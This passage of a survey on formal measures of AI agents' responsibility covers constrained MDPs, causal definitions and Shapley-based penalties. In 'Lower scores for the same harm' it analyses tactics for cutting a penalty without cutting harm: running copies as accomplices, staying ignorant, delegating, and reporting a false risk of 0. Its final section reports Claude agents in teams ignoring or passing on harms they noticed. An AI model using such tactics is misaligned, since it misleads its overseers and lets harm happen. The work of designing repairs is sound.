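The two impossible cases follow from a theorem in Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). If an agent has several objectives, a single reward function can reproduce the intended ranking of all policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to be right because algorithms for complex tasks rarely find the best policy. If only the top policy mattered, a designer could write a reward function that favors any policy that always picks the same action in the same state.

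An upper limit on responsibility can lead an agent to choose a policy that it would not choose under any fixed penalty per unit of responsibility. Suppose an agent has three policies and cannot choose between them at random. Policies 1, 2 and 3 have responsibilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and task values of 0, 4 and 10. With an upper limit of 0.5 on responsibility, the agent chooses policy 2. With a penalty of λ per unit of responsibility, policy 2 is better than policy 1 only if λ is below 8, and better than policy 3 only if λ is above 12, so no value of λ makes policy 2 the best choice.

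Skalse and Abate also examine "modal" tasks, such as always being able to return to the starting point, which depend on what an agent could have done as well as on what it did. They prove that ordinary reward functions typically cannot express such tasks. Measures of responsibility are similar because they compare an action with its alternatives. The charge c(s, a) fits into a reward function only because the designer has already used the transition probabilities to find the safest alternative. If these probabilities change, the designer must recalculate the charges.

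Measures for groups also need information about the other agents. A fisherman's MDP can include the probability that at least ten others will overfish, but not what all 100 could have achieved by coordinating. Even if the designer adds this information, each agent's penalty may change when another agent changes its policy. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* therefore treats the choice of policy as a strategic problem. For example, drivers weigh travel time against a possible responsibility penalty for a collision.

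### Constraints instead of penalties

Nashed and colleagues write that changing the reward function is often the easiest way to make an agent behave ethically, but also the least effective. It is still the most popular method. The designer controls the agent's behavior only indirectly, and no general theory explains which rewards will produce a desired policy. Because all outcomes share one scale, the agent will always accept a bad outcome for a large enough future reward.

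Nashed and colleagues see several advantages in a constrained MDP, where the agent maximizes its reward subject to explicit limits, such as how often it may take a certain action in a certain state. Constraints can guarantee what an agent does in individual cases. They also make the designer's moral assumptions visible, and non-experts can discuss them. But good constraints are hard to choose, and developers rarely use constraints because of their complexity.

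Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, separate the task from the moral rule in this way. Their system looks for the most valuable policy among those that satisfy the rule. They express the rule in terms of μ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. A limit on the expected total charge then has the form

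Σ μ(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest total that the designer will accept. This constraint is linear in μ, so standard linear programming can find the best policy. Svegliato and colleagues also allow nonlinear rules, which need other solution methods. They call the largest loss of value that a rule causes in any state the "price of morality". If no policy satisfies the rule, the designer has to reconsider the system.

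They also had planning and robotics experts build systems that had to meet moral requirements. The experts made fewer errors and took less time with this method than when they modified the decision-making model directly.

The effect of a constraint still depends on the measure it uses. Suppose a designer limits the total charge for shortcuts to 0.3, without discounting. If the designer calculates each charge by assuming safe conduct afterwards, the agent can take three shortcuts, with a total risk of harm of 0.271. If the designer instead takes later shortcuts as given, 20 shortcuts also satisfy the limit, because their total charge is only 0.270, although the risk of harm is 0.878.

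### Causal models of decentralized decision processes

When several agents act over time, a causal model must also represent how they would have responded to one another. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) build such models for decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs). In a Dec-POMDP, several agents act at each step, and each has only its own observations, which may be incomplete or wrong. An agent's information state contains whatever it uses to choose its next action, such as its memory of earlier moves.

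The translation replaces every probability with an equation and a random noise variable. For the state S at time t and the action of agent i, the equations have the form

S(t) = g(S(t − 1), A(t − 1), U) and Aᵢ(t) = gᵢ(Iᵢ(t), Uᵢ),

where A contains all the agents' actions, Iᵢ is agent i's information state, and U and Uᵢ are independent noise. Observations and information states get similar equations. The noise values serve as the context, so they stay the same when one changes an agent's action, but the other agents can react to the change. This translation is always possible, but as in the ambulance case, several causal models may fit the same process.

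Triantafyllou and colleagues use these models to show problems with two definitions of cause. In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will take the second only if the water is not already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. If he had not, he would have poisoned it at the second. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore his poisoning the water the first time together with his not poisoning it the second time. Counting his later restraint as part of the cause seems odd. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this by holding the second action fixed, so the first poisoning alone is the cause.

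The modified definition fails in the second example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine, and an assassin who sees this poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The bodyguard's choice counts as a cause under the definition because, with the assassin's action held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death. Adding an ordering by normality does not help, because the victim survives only if the assassin poisons the drink with the antidote. If this is less normal than what happened, the death has no cause under the definition.

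The new definition starts with a smallest set of actions such that changing all of them would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information state in the changed history. Otherwise, it belongs to the contingency. In the first example, the assassin would have found unpoisoned water at his second opportunity, so only the first poisoning is part of the cause. In the second, changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is not a cause.

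The paper's rules do not count the agent's own actions in the contingency, because an agent's further mistakes could then lower its responsibility, as with the shortcuts. The assassin therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, instead of 1/2 under Alechina and colleagues' rule. The new rules also average over different ways the outcome could have been prevented, using weights the designer chooses.

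Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel with two teams of two players. In each round, the team whose two cards have the higher total wins a prize card. They examined 250 games that one team failed to win and searched for the actions that caused each failure. One five-round game ended in a 0–0 draw and had 19 combinations of cause, contingency and alternative actions.

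In games where the team took 12 actions, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition typically counted at least two actions as parts of causes when the agent would have faced a different situation in the changed history. The but-for test typically counted at least three. When such problems were corrected, the largest combined change in the two teammates' degrees of responsibility ranged from 0.5 to 1.12, depending on the rule.

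These are the largest changes in any game, not averages. The experiment measures how often the older definitions violate properties that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed themselves, and it does not test whether people would agree with the corrected results. It does show that the choice of definition can matter a great deal in ordinary play as well as in invented stories about assassins.

The search required the investigator to know every agent's policy and all the noise, and it tried every possible alternative action. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces this exhaustive search with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the more promising alternatives.

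### Effects through other agents

An action may make a large difference only because of how another agent would have responded to it. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) study a simulation in which an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override them. A different recommendation might have saved a patient because the treatment was better, or because the clinician would have overridden it.

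To separate these effects, they first work out how the clinician would have acted after the different recommendation. They then replay the case with those clinician actions but the AI system's original recommendations. Any change in the outcome is the effect that passes through the clinician. They examined recommendations that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the system and overrode it fairly rarely, close to 40 percent of these recommendations had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone.

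These figures depend on noise monotonicity, the assumption that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that higher noise never leads to a lower value. Every multi-agent MDP has a causal model that satisfies this assumption, so transition data cannot refute it. In the ambulance case, this assumption selects the storm model. In a separate test with a known causal model, using the wrong order sometimes caused large errors.

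In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the total effect of an action into parts. In one simulated case, the clinician accepted the AI system's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. If the clinician had instead given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this effect, 54.4 percent came through changes in the patient's condition and 45.6 percent through later decisions by the clinician and the AI system. The paper uses the Shapley value to divide the second part between the clinician and the AI system, because their separate effects usually do not add up to that part.

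This division could make blame depend on what an agent should have foreseen. A clinician may be able to predict how a drug will affect a patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond. If the clinician is not to blame for the effect of the system's responses, the clinician still bears 73.5 percent of the blame. The other 26.5 percent does not automatically pass to the AI system, because the calculation measures how its responses would have changed the outcome, not whether it should have acted differently.

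## How would an agent behave if it counted its responsibility as a cost?

A planning agent has to estimate its responsibility before it knows the outcome. It can then reject any plan that might make it responsible for a harm, or it can subtract a responsibility penalty from its reward and accept some responsibility when the reward is high enough.

### Plans that avoid responsibility

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, study the first approach. In their model, several agents act at the same time at each step, and each follows a fixed sequence of actions. An agent knows what every action does, but not what the others will do, and it may be unsure of the starting state. Nobody is responsible for an unavoidable outcome. Otherwise, an agent can be responsible in three ways:

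- **Active responsibility:** The agent's actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others did.
- **Passive responsibility:** The agent could have prevented the outcome by acting differently, as in the but-for test.
- **Contributive responsibility:** The agent's actions pass the NESS test, as a necessary part of a set of actions that guaranteed the outcome.

If three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough, none of them is actively or passively responsible, but all three are contributively responsible.

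An agent anticipates responsibility if its plan would make it responsible in at least one case it considers possible. The model has no probabilities, so a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one. Each man anticipates passive responsibility before he pushes, because it is possible that only one of the others will push, which would make his own push decisive.

Parker and colleagues prove that every agent has a plan with no anticipated active responsibility, if active responsibility also requires the agent to know that its actions guarantee the outcome. This is because if all of its plans guaranteed the outcome, the outcome would be unavoidable and nobody would be responsible. But avoiding active responsibility does little to prevent harm, because the three men can push the car off the cliff without any of them being actively responsible.

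Avoiding passive responsibility is more effective. If no agent's plan involves anticipated passive responsibility for a harm, the harm will not occur unless it was unavoidable. Suppose an avoidable harm does occur, and we fix the agents' actions one at a time until the harm is guaranteed. The last agent whose action we fix is contributively responsible, and its action would have been decisive if the remaining agents had acted in some other way, so it should have anticipated passive responsibility. The agents can coordinate like this without communicating. If each of the three men avoids anticipated passive responsibility, nobody pushes the car.

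Sometimes no such plan exists. In another of their examples, two cars approach a junction, and at each of two steps a car can either move or wait. Car 1 does not know whether car 2 has already crossed. It can avoid all responsibility for a crash by waiting both times, but then it is actively responsible for not getting across. If its goal is to cross without a crash, every plan carries some anticipated passive responsibility for failure, because car 2 might move at the same step.

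The agent then needs a way to choose among plans that all carry some responsibility. In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) have the agent choose by considering whether it would have an excuse. They study a single agent whose strategy can react to its environment. They describe outcomes in LTLf, a logic for finite sequences of events, so an outcome can be something like "the plant has been watered exactly once".

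One strategy dominates another if it avoids the harm in every case where the other does. An agent has "inexcusable" passive responsibility if it could have avoided the harm with a strategy that dominates the one it used. Suppose a robot must ensure that a plant gets water exactly once, but it might rain.

| Robot's strategy | No rain | Rain only in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the morning and evening | Too much water | Too much water |
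| Water only in the morning | Success | Too much water |
| Never water | No water | Success |

If the robot waters the plant in the morning and it rains in the evening, the robot is passively responsible for the excess water, because it could have left the plant alone. But it has an excuse, because leaving the plant alone would have failed if it hadn't rained. It would have no excuse for watering twice, because that never succeeds.

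De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent anticipates inexcusable responsibility exactly when its strategy is not "best-effort", meaning that another strategy dominates it by doing at least as well in every case and better in some. Best-effort strategies always exist, so an agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility. These strategies also avoid ordinary passive responsibility whenever possible. The published version of the paper, *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025), introduces "strong passive responsibility", which is also based on dominance.

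Checking for inexcusable responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the outcome's description, so the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential of that length. Checking for ordinary passive responsibility is PSPACE-complete in the same length, so the memory needed grows only polynomially.

Ignoring probabilities can also excuse reckless behavior. Suppose braking at a junction almost always prevents a crash, but causes one in the rare case that a truck behind the car fails to stop. Braking then does not dominate driving on. If these are the only two strategies, a car that never brakes is using a best-effort strategy and always has an excuse.

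### Reward minus responsibility

Mu, Najib and Oren (2024), in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, add probabilities and define degrees of active and passive responsibility. They give each agent a utility that combines its reward with its responsibility, and show how to compute a Nash equilibrium in PSPACE. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

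In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib use the Shapley value instead. The agents act at the same time in each state, and chance may affect the next state. A strategy gives the probability of each action in the current state. For a combination of strategies σ and a harm φ, the value of a group A is

v(A) = the lowest probability of φ if the members of A keep their strategies in σ and everyone else tries to prevent φ.

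For the group of all agents, v is the probability of the harm under σ. For the empty group, it is the lowest probability that the agents could have achieved together. The difference between the two is the total responsibility, and agent i's share Dᵢ is its Shapley value. The agent's utility is

uᵢ(σ) = expected reward of i − λ · Dᵢ(σ, φ),

where λ is the penalty per unit of responsibility. The share depends only on strategies and probabilities, not on whether the harm occurs, so an agent that knows the other agents' strategies can calculate it in advance.

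Mu and Najib's main example is an icy junction. Two cars will crash if neither stops. If they brake, car 1 still fails to stop with probability 0.2, and car 2 with probability 0.6. If neither brakes, the values are

v({1, 2}) = 1, v({1}) = 0.6, v({2}) = 0.2 and v(∅) = 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12.

The shares are therefore

D₁ = ½ · (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.2) = 0.64,

D₂ = ½ · (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

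They add up to 0.88 instead of 1 because the risk of a crash would still have been 0.12 if both cars had braked.

Car 1 has the larger share because it was more likely to be able to stop. If a and b are the probabilities that cars 1 and 2 fail to stop when they brake, car 1's share is ½(1 − a)(1 + b). Worn tires that raised a from 0.2 to 0.6 would therefore halve car 1's share to 0.32, although the crash is certain either way. It makes sense to blame a driver less for not braking if braking would probably have failed, but this gives an agent that wants to reduce its penalty a reason to neglect its tires, unless the model also includes its maintenance decisions.

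Mu and Najib also give payoffs for the junction. Braking is worth 3 to car 1 and 1 to car 2, while not braking is worth 2 to car 1 and 3 to car 2. A crash has a further cost of 3 for car 1 and 1 for car 2. The equilibrium they report relies on a formula that gives car 2 a share of 0 when neither car brakes, which conflicts with the 0.24 above. The figures below are therefore a new calculation from their definitions. Each payoff is the value of the car's action minus the expected cost of a crash.

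| Car 1 | Car 2 | Crash risk | Share of car 1 | Share of car 2 | Payoff of car 1 | Payoff of car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Brakes | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 2.64 | 0.88 |
| Brakes | Doesn't brake | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| Doesn't brake | Brakes | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Doesn't brake | Doesn't brake | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | −1 | 2 |

Car 1 always brakes, because braking gives it a higher payoff and a lower share whatever car 2 does. Braking then reduces car 2's payoff by 2.80 − 0.88 = 1.92 and its share by 0.08, so car 2 brakes only if λ is greater than 1.92/0.08 = 24. If car 2 brakes, the crash risk falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

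A penalty this high is justified only if a crash does enough harm to other people. Car 2 loses 1.92 by braking and lowers the crash risk by 0.08, so braking is worthwhile only if a crash harms everyone else by more than 24 in total. Car 1 accounts for 3 of that, so pedestrians and others would have to lose more than 21. The share does not measure this harm, so the designer has to estimate it separately to choose λ.

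In this equilibrium, car 2's share equals the risk that it adds, but the two can differ. If car 1 never braked, car 2 could lower the crash risk by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6, by braking, but its share would fall by only 0.24. Car 2 would then need a λ above 6.67 to brake, compared with 4 if the penalty were based on the added risk. An agent's Shapley share can also rise after it switches to a better policy, as in the earlier game.

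Mu and Najib prove that an equilibrium can be found in PSPACE if the harm consists of reaching certain states or of failing to stay within a safe set. However, the proof assumes that an agent's share is a linear function of the probabilities in its own strategy. This is true at the junction but not in games like the following, which the proof therefore does not cover. Suppose two cars crash if they choose the same side, and car 2 chooses left. Car 1's share is 1/2 if it chooses left and 0 if it chooses right. If car 1 tosses a coin, linearity would give 1/4, but the definition gives 1/2, because a coin toss leaves a crash risk of 1/2 whatever car 2 does.

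### Lower scores for the same harm

Suppose an agent can gain 10 from an action that is certain to cause a harm, and λ is 30. If its responsibility is 1, the action is worth 10 − 30 = −20, so the agent does not take it. But the agent may be able to reduce its responsibility without reducing the harm. The table shows the effects of four tactics. The last two columns use Parker and colleagues' definition of anticipated responsibility, and active responsibility again requires knowledge.

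| Tactic | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness | Mu and Najib's share | Active responsibility | Passive responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Three others also do enough to cause the harm | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent avoids learning about the danger | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| The agent has another agent do it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | No | Yes |
| Three others also fail to prevent the harm | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | No | Yes |

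An agent could lower its penalty by adding redundant contributors. If any one of n acts is enough to cause the harm, each agent has a degree of blame and a Shapley share of 1/n. With four agents, the penalty is 7.5, which leaves the action with a net value of 2.5, so the agent now takes it. One accomplice who is certain to act is enough to reduce the agent's degree of blameworthiness to 0. A program that can run copies of itself could use them as accomplices.

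Starting copies of itself does not lower an agent's anticipated passive responsibility, because the agent must allow for the possibility that the others hold back. A per-step penalty based on the lowest achievable risk can also prevent this tactic. If the copies are certain to cause the harm once running, starting them makes it unavoidable, so that decision receives the full penalty.

**Staying ignorant.** Suppose an agent clearing a disk gains 5 by deleting a folder. One folder in ten contains the only copy of someone's records. The agent loses 1 if it checks the folder first, and λ is 20.

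| Plan | Expected reward | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without checking, assuming a risk of 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Check, and delete only if another copy exists | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Delete without checking, assuming no risk | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that uses the correct probability will check, so ignorance is not an advantage in itself. It becomes one if the penalty depends on beliefs the agent can influence. For example, if developers calculate the degree of blame from the probabilities an agent reports, training will reward it for reporting a risk of 0. Heitzig and Hiller's negligence measure has a similar weakness, because it gives a score of 0 to an agent that skips research and guesses.

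This tactic does not affect Mu and Najib's share, because the share uses the probabilities in the model. It also does not reduce De Giacomo and colleagues' inexcusable responsibility, because checking first avoids the loss of records in every case and so dominates deleting without a check.

An agent that asks another agent to cause the harm is no longer actively responsible, because the other agent could refuse. Heitzig and Hiller's guaranteed-likelihood measure gives the first agent 0 for the same reason. The Shapley value divides the responsibility equally between the two agents, so the first agent's penalty falls to 15, which is still more than the gain of 10. In a chain of four agents, where the harm occurs only if each one passes on or carries out the order, the first agent's penalty would fall to 7.5, which is less than the gain.

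The degrees of blame and blameworthiness stay at 1 if the agent is certain that the other will obey. They fall only if the agent can claim to have been unsure, perhaps because it gave vague instructions.

**Refusing to prevent harm.** Suppose four agents could each prevent a harm at a cost of 10, and λ is again 30. If nobody helps, each has a Shapley share of 1/4 and a penalty of 7.5. Helping costs more than this, so all four refuse. With n agents, nobody helps unless λ is greater than n times the cost of helping. If the penalty were based on the degree of blame instead, an agent that expected nobody else to help would have a degree of 1 and a penalty of 30 for refusing, so it would rather help.

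The degree of blameworthiness is also 1 without its allowance for cost, but an agent that plans with the allowance counts the cost twice, once as a loss to itself and once as an excuse. Suppose a robot is in Bob's position and can save someone only by wrecking itself. With the same cost of 100 and an N of 200, its degree of blameworthiness for refusing is again 0.5, so it saves the person only if λ is greater than 200. Without the allowance, it would do so for any λ above 100. The excuse may be appropriate when judging an agent after the event, but a planner that already includes the cost in its utility should use δ, the difference in probability, on its own.

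Measures that ignore omissions make refusal even easier. For example, Richens and colleagues' penalty for harm is zero when an agent refuses to help, if the default is to do nothing.

Anticipated passive responsibility resists all four tactics because it requires only one possible case in which the agent's choice is decisive. But for the same reason, it does not distinguish a slight risk from a near certainty, and an agent may have no plan that avoids it.

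### Repairs

One fix is to calculate responsibility for the whole group and count the full amount against every contributor, which resembles joint and several liability. In the example with redundant contributors, each of the four agents then faces a penalty of 30 for a gain of 10, so none of them acts. The designer has to calculate the group's degree of blameworthiness directly, because the members' degrees add up to 0.

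An agent should count a responsibility cost only if it contributes to the harm. If it counts the cost whenever its group causes harm, and it expects the others to cause the harm anyway, it loses 30 whether or not it takes part, so it might as well take part and gain 10. Copies of one program are an exception if they all make the same choice, because when one refuses they all do, which prevents the harm. The agents' responsibility costs add up to more than the harm, which is acceptable for guiding choices but not for dividing damages.

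*Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* extends group responsibility to cases in which the probability of an unsafe outcome was unacceptably high, so a group can be responsible even if, by luck, the outcome did not occur.

A second repair is to use the beliefs the agent should have had. In the disk example, the designer can take the risk of 0.1 from records of earlier deletions instead of from the agent's own estimate. Checking is then the better plan. If a check cost 2 instead of 1, the agent would skip it, because the total would be 2.5 with a check and 3 without. This is the right decision if λ reflects how bad losing the records would be. The same method works for delegation if the designer independently estimates how likely the other agent is to obey.

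The third repair is to subtract a separate cost for the harm itself:

u = reward − κ · Pr(harm) − λ · responsibility,

where κ is the cost of the harm. If κ is 30, an agent that would have to recruit others to cause the harm no longer gains by doing so, even if its responsibility falls to 0. Delegating does not pay either, and an agent that expects nobody else to help will pay 10 to prevent the harm. At the icy junction, a κ of 24 has the same effect on car 2 as a λ of 24, as long as car 1 brakes.

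However, a cost for harm does not change an agent's behavior if the agent thinks the harm is certain anyway. Suppose each of the three workers in the cellar gains 1 by opening a valve and expects the other two to open theirs. Each worker then expects the same cost from the flood whether or not they open their own valve, so all three open them. A responsibility penalty can prevent this. Under Beckers's measure, a worker who opens a valve has a degree of α for being a cause of the flood. If λ · α is greater than the gain of 1, all three leave their valves shut and the cellar stays dry. Like Parker and colleagues' agents, they prevent the harm without communicating, although each wrongly expected the others to cause it.

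A high κ also gives an agent a reason to stop other agents from causing harm, perhaps by overriding people's decisions. Penalties for passive responsibility have the same effect, because they cover failures to intervene. A designer who uses either may therefore also need to limit how the agent is allowed to intervene.

### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

The calculations above assume that agents maximize a known utility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) instead observed how language-model agents behave when they share a task, to see whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. They did not give the agents a responsibility penalty or calculate any of these measures, and they distinguish their notion of diffusion of responsibility from Naumov and Tao's formal one.

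In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records for training, and the researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It could not do both, because catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average to at least $1,445. The safety score was the proportion of sepsis cases that the program caught.

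Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, using the same model for everyone on a team, and typically ran each combination about 30 times. The team's average safety score was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6. The gap was about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

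In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points. A model's results in one task therefore do not predict how well it will work in a team on another.

To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that the program was harmful and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Agents that noticed a problem sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

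The researchers then estimated how much of the difference in safety scores these three behaviors could explain. The table shows the average improvement over the basic team across the five models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Improvement, sepsis | Part left after accounting for the three behaviors | Improvement, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.039 | 0.124 |
| Team with a group chat | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
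| Team with a safety lead | 0.264 | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| Team with a safety document | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.053 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 0.318 | 0.120 | 0.085 |

In the sepsis task, the three behaviors account for 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams. In the news task, they account for only 16 percent, which is not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the gap in the sepsis task, but not for most of the gap in the news task.

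The 84 percent is also not a causal estimate, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but the agents determined whether they tested, noticed and fixed problems. The model that read the transcripts had access to how each program had performed, which could have biased its judgments, although it had to support each positive finding with a quotation.

The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. The safety document stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable arrangement, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task. The document did not make agents more likely to test the program or notice harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it worked by making each coder more cautious.

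Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety and should fix any problem they saw did not reliably close the gap. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close it either. A responsibility penalty for every member might work differently from an instruction, but the experiment gives no direct evidence about that.

The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with something unethical, such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, proposals by teams scored lower on ethics than those by a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead to the team raised its score above the single agent's. The gaps were smaller with most of the other models.

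All the models in the study were Claude models. The researchers also used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the standard, so a smaller gap means that a team behaved more like a single agent, not that it chose the best possible balance.
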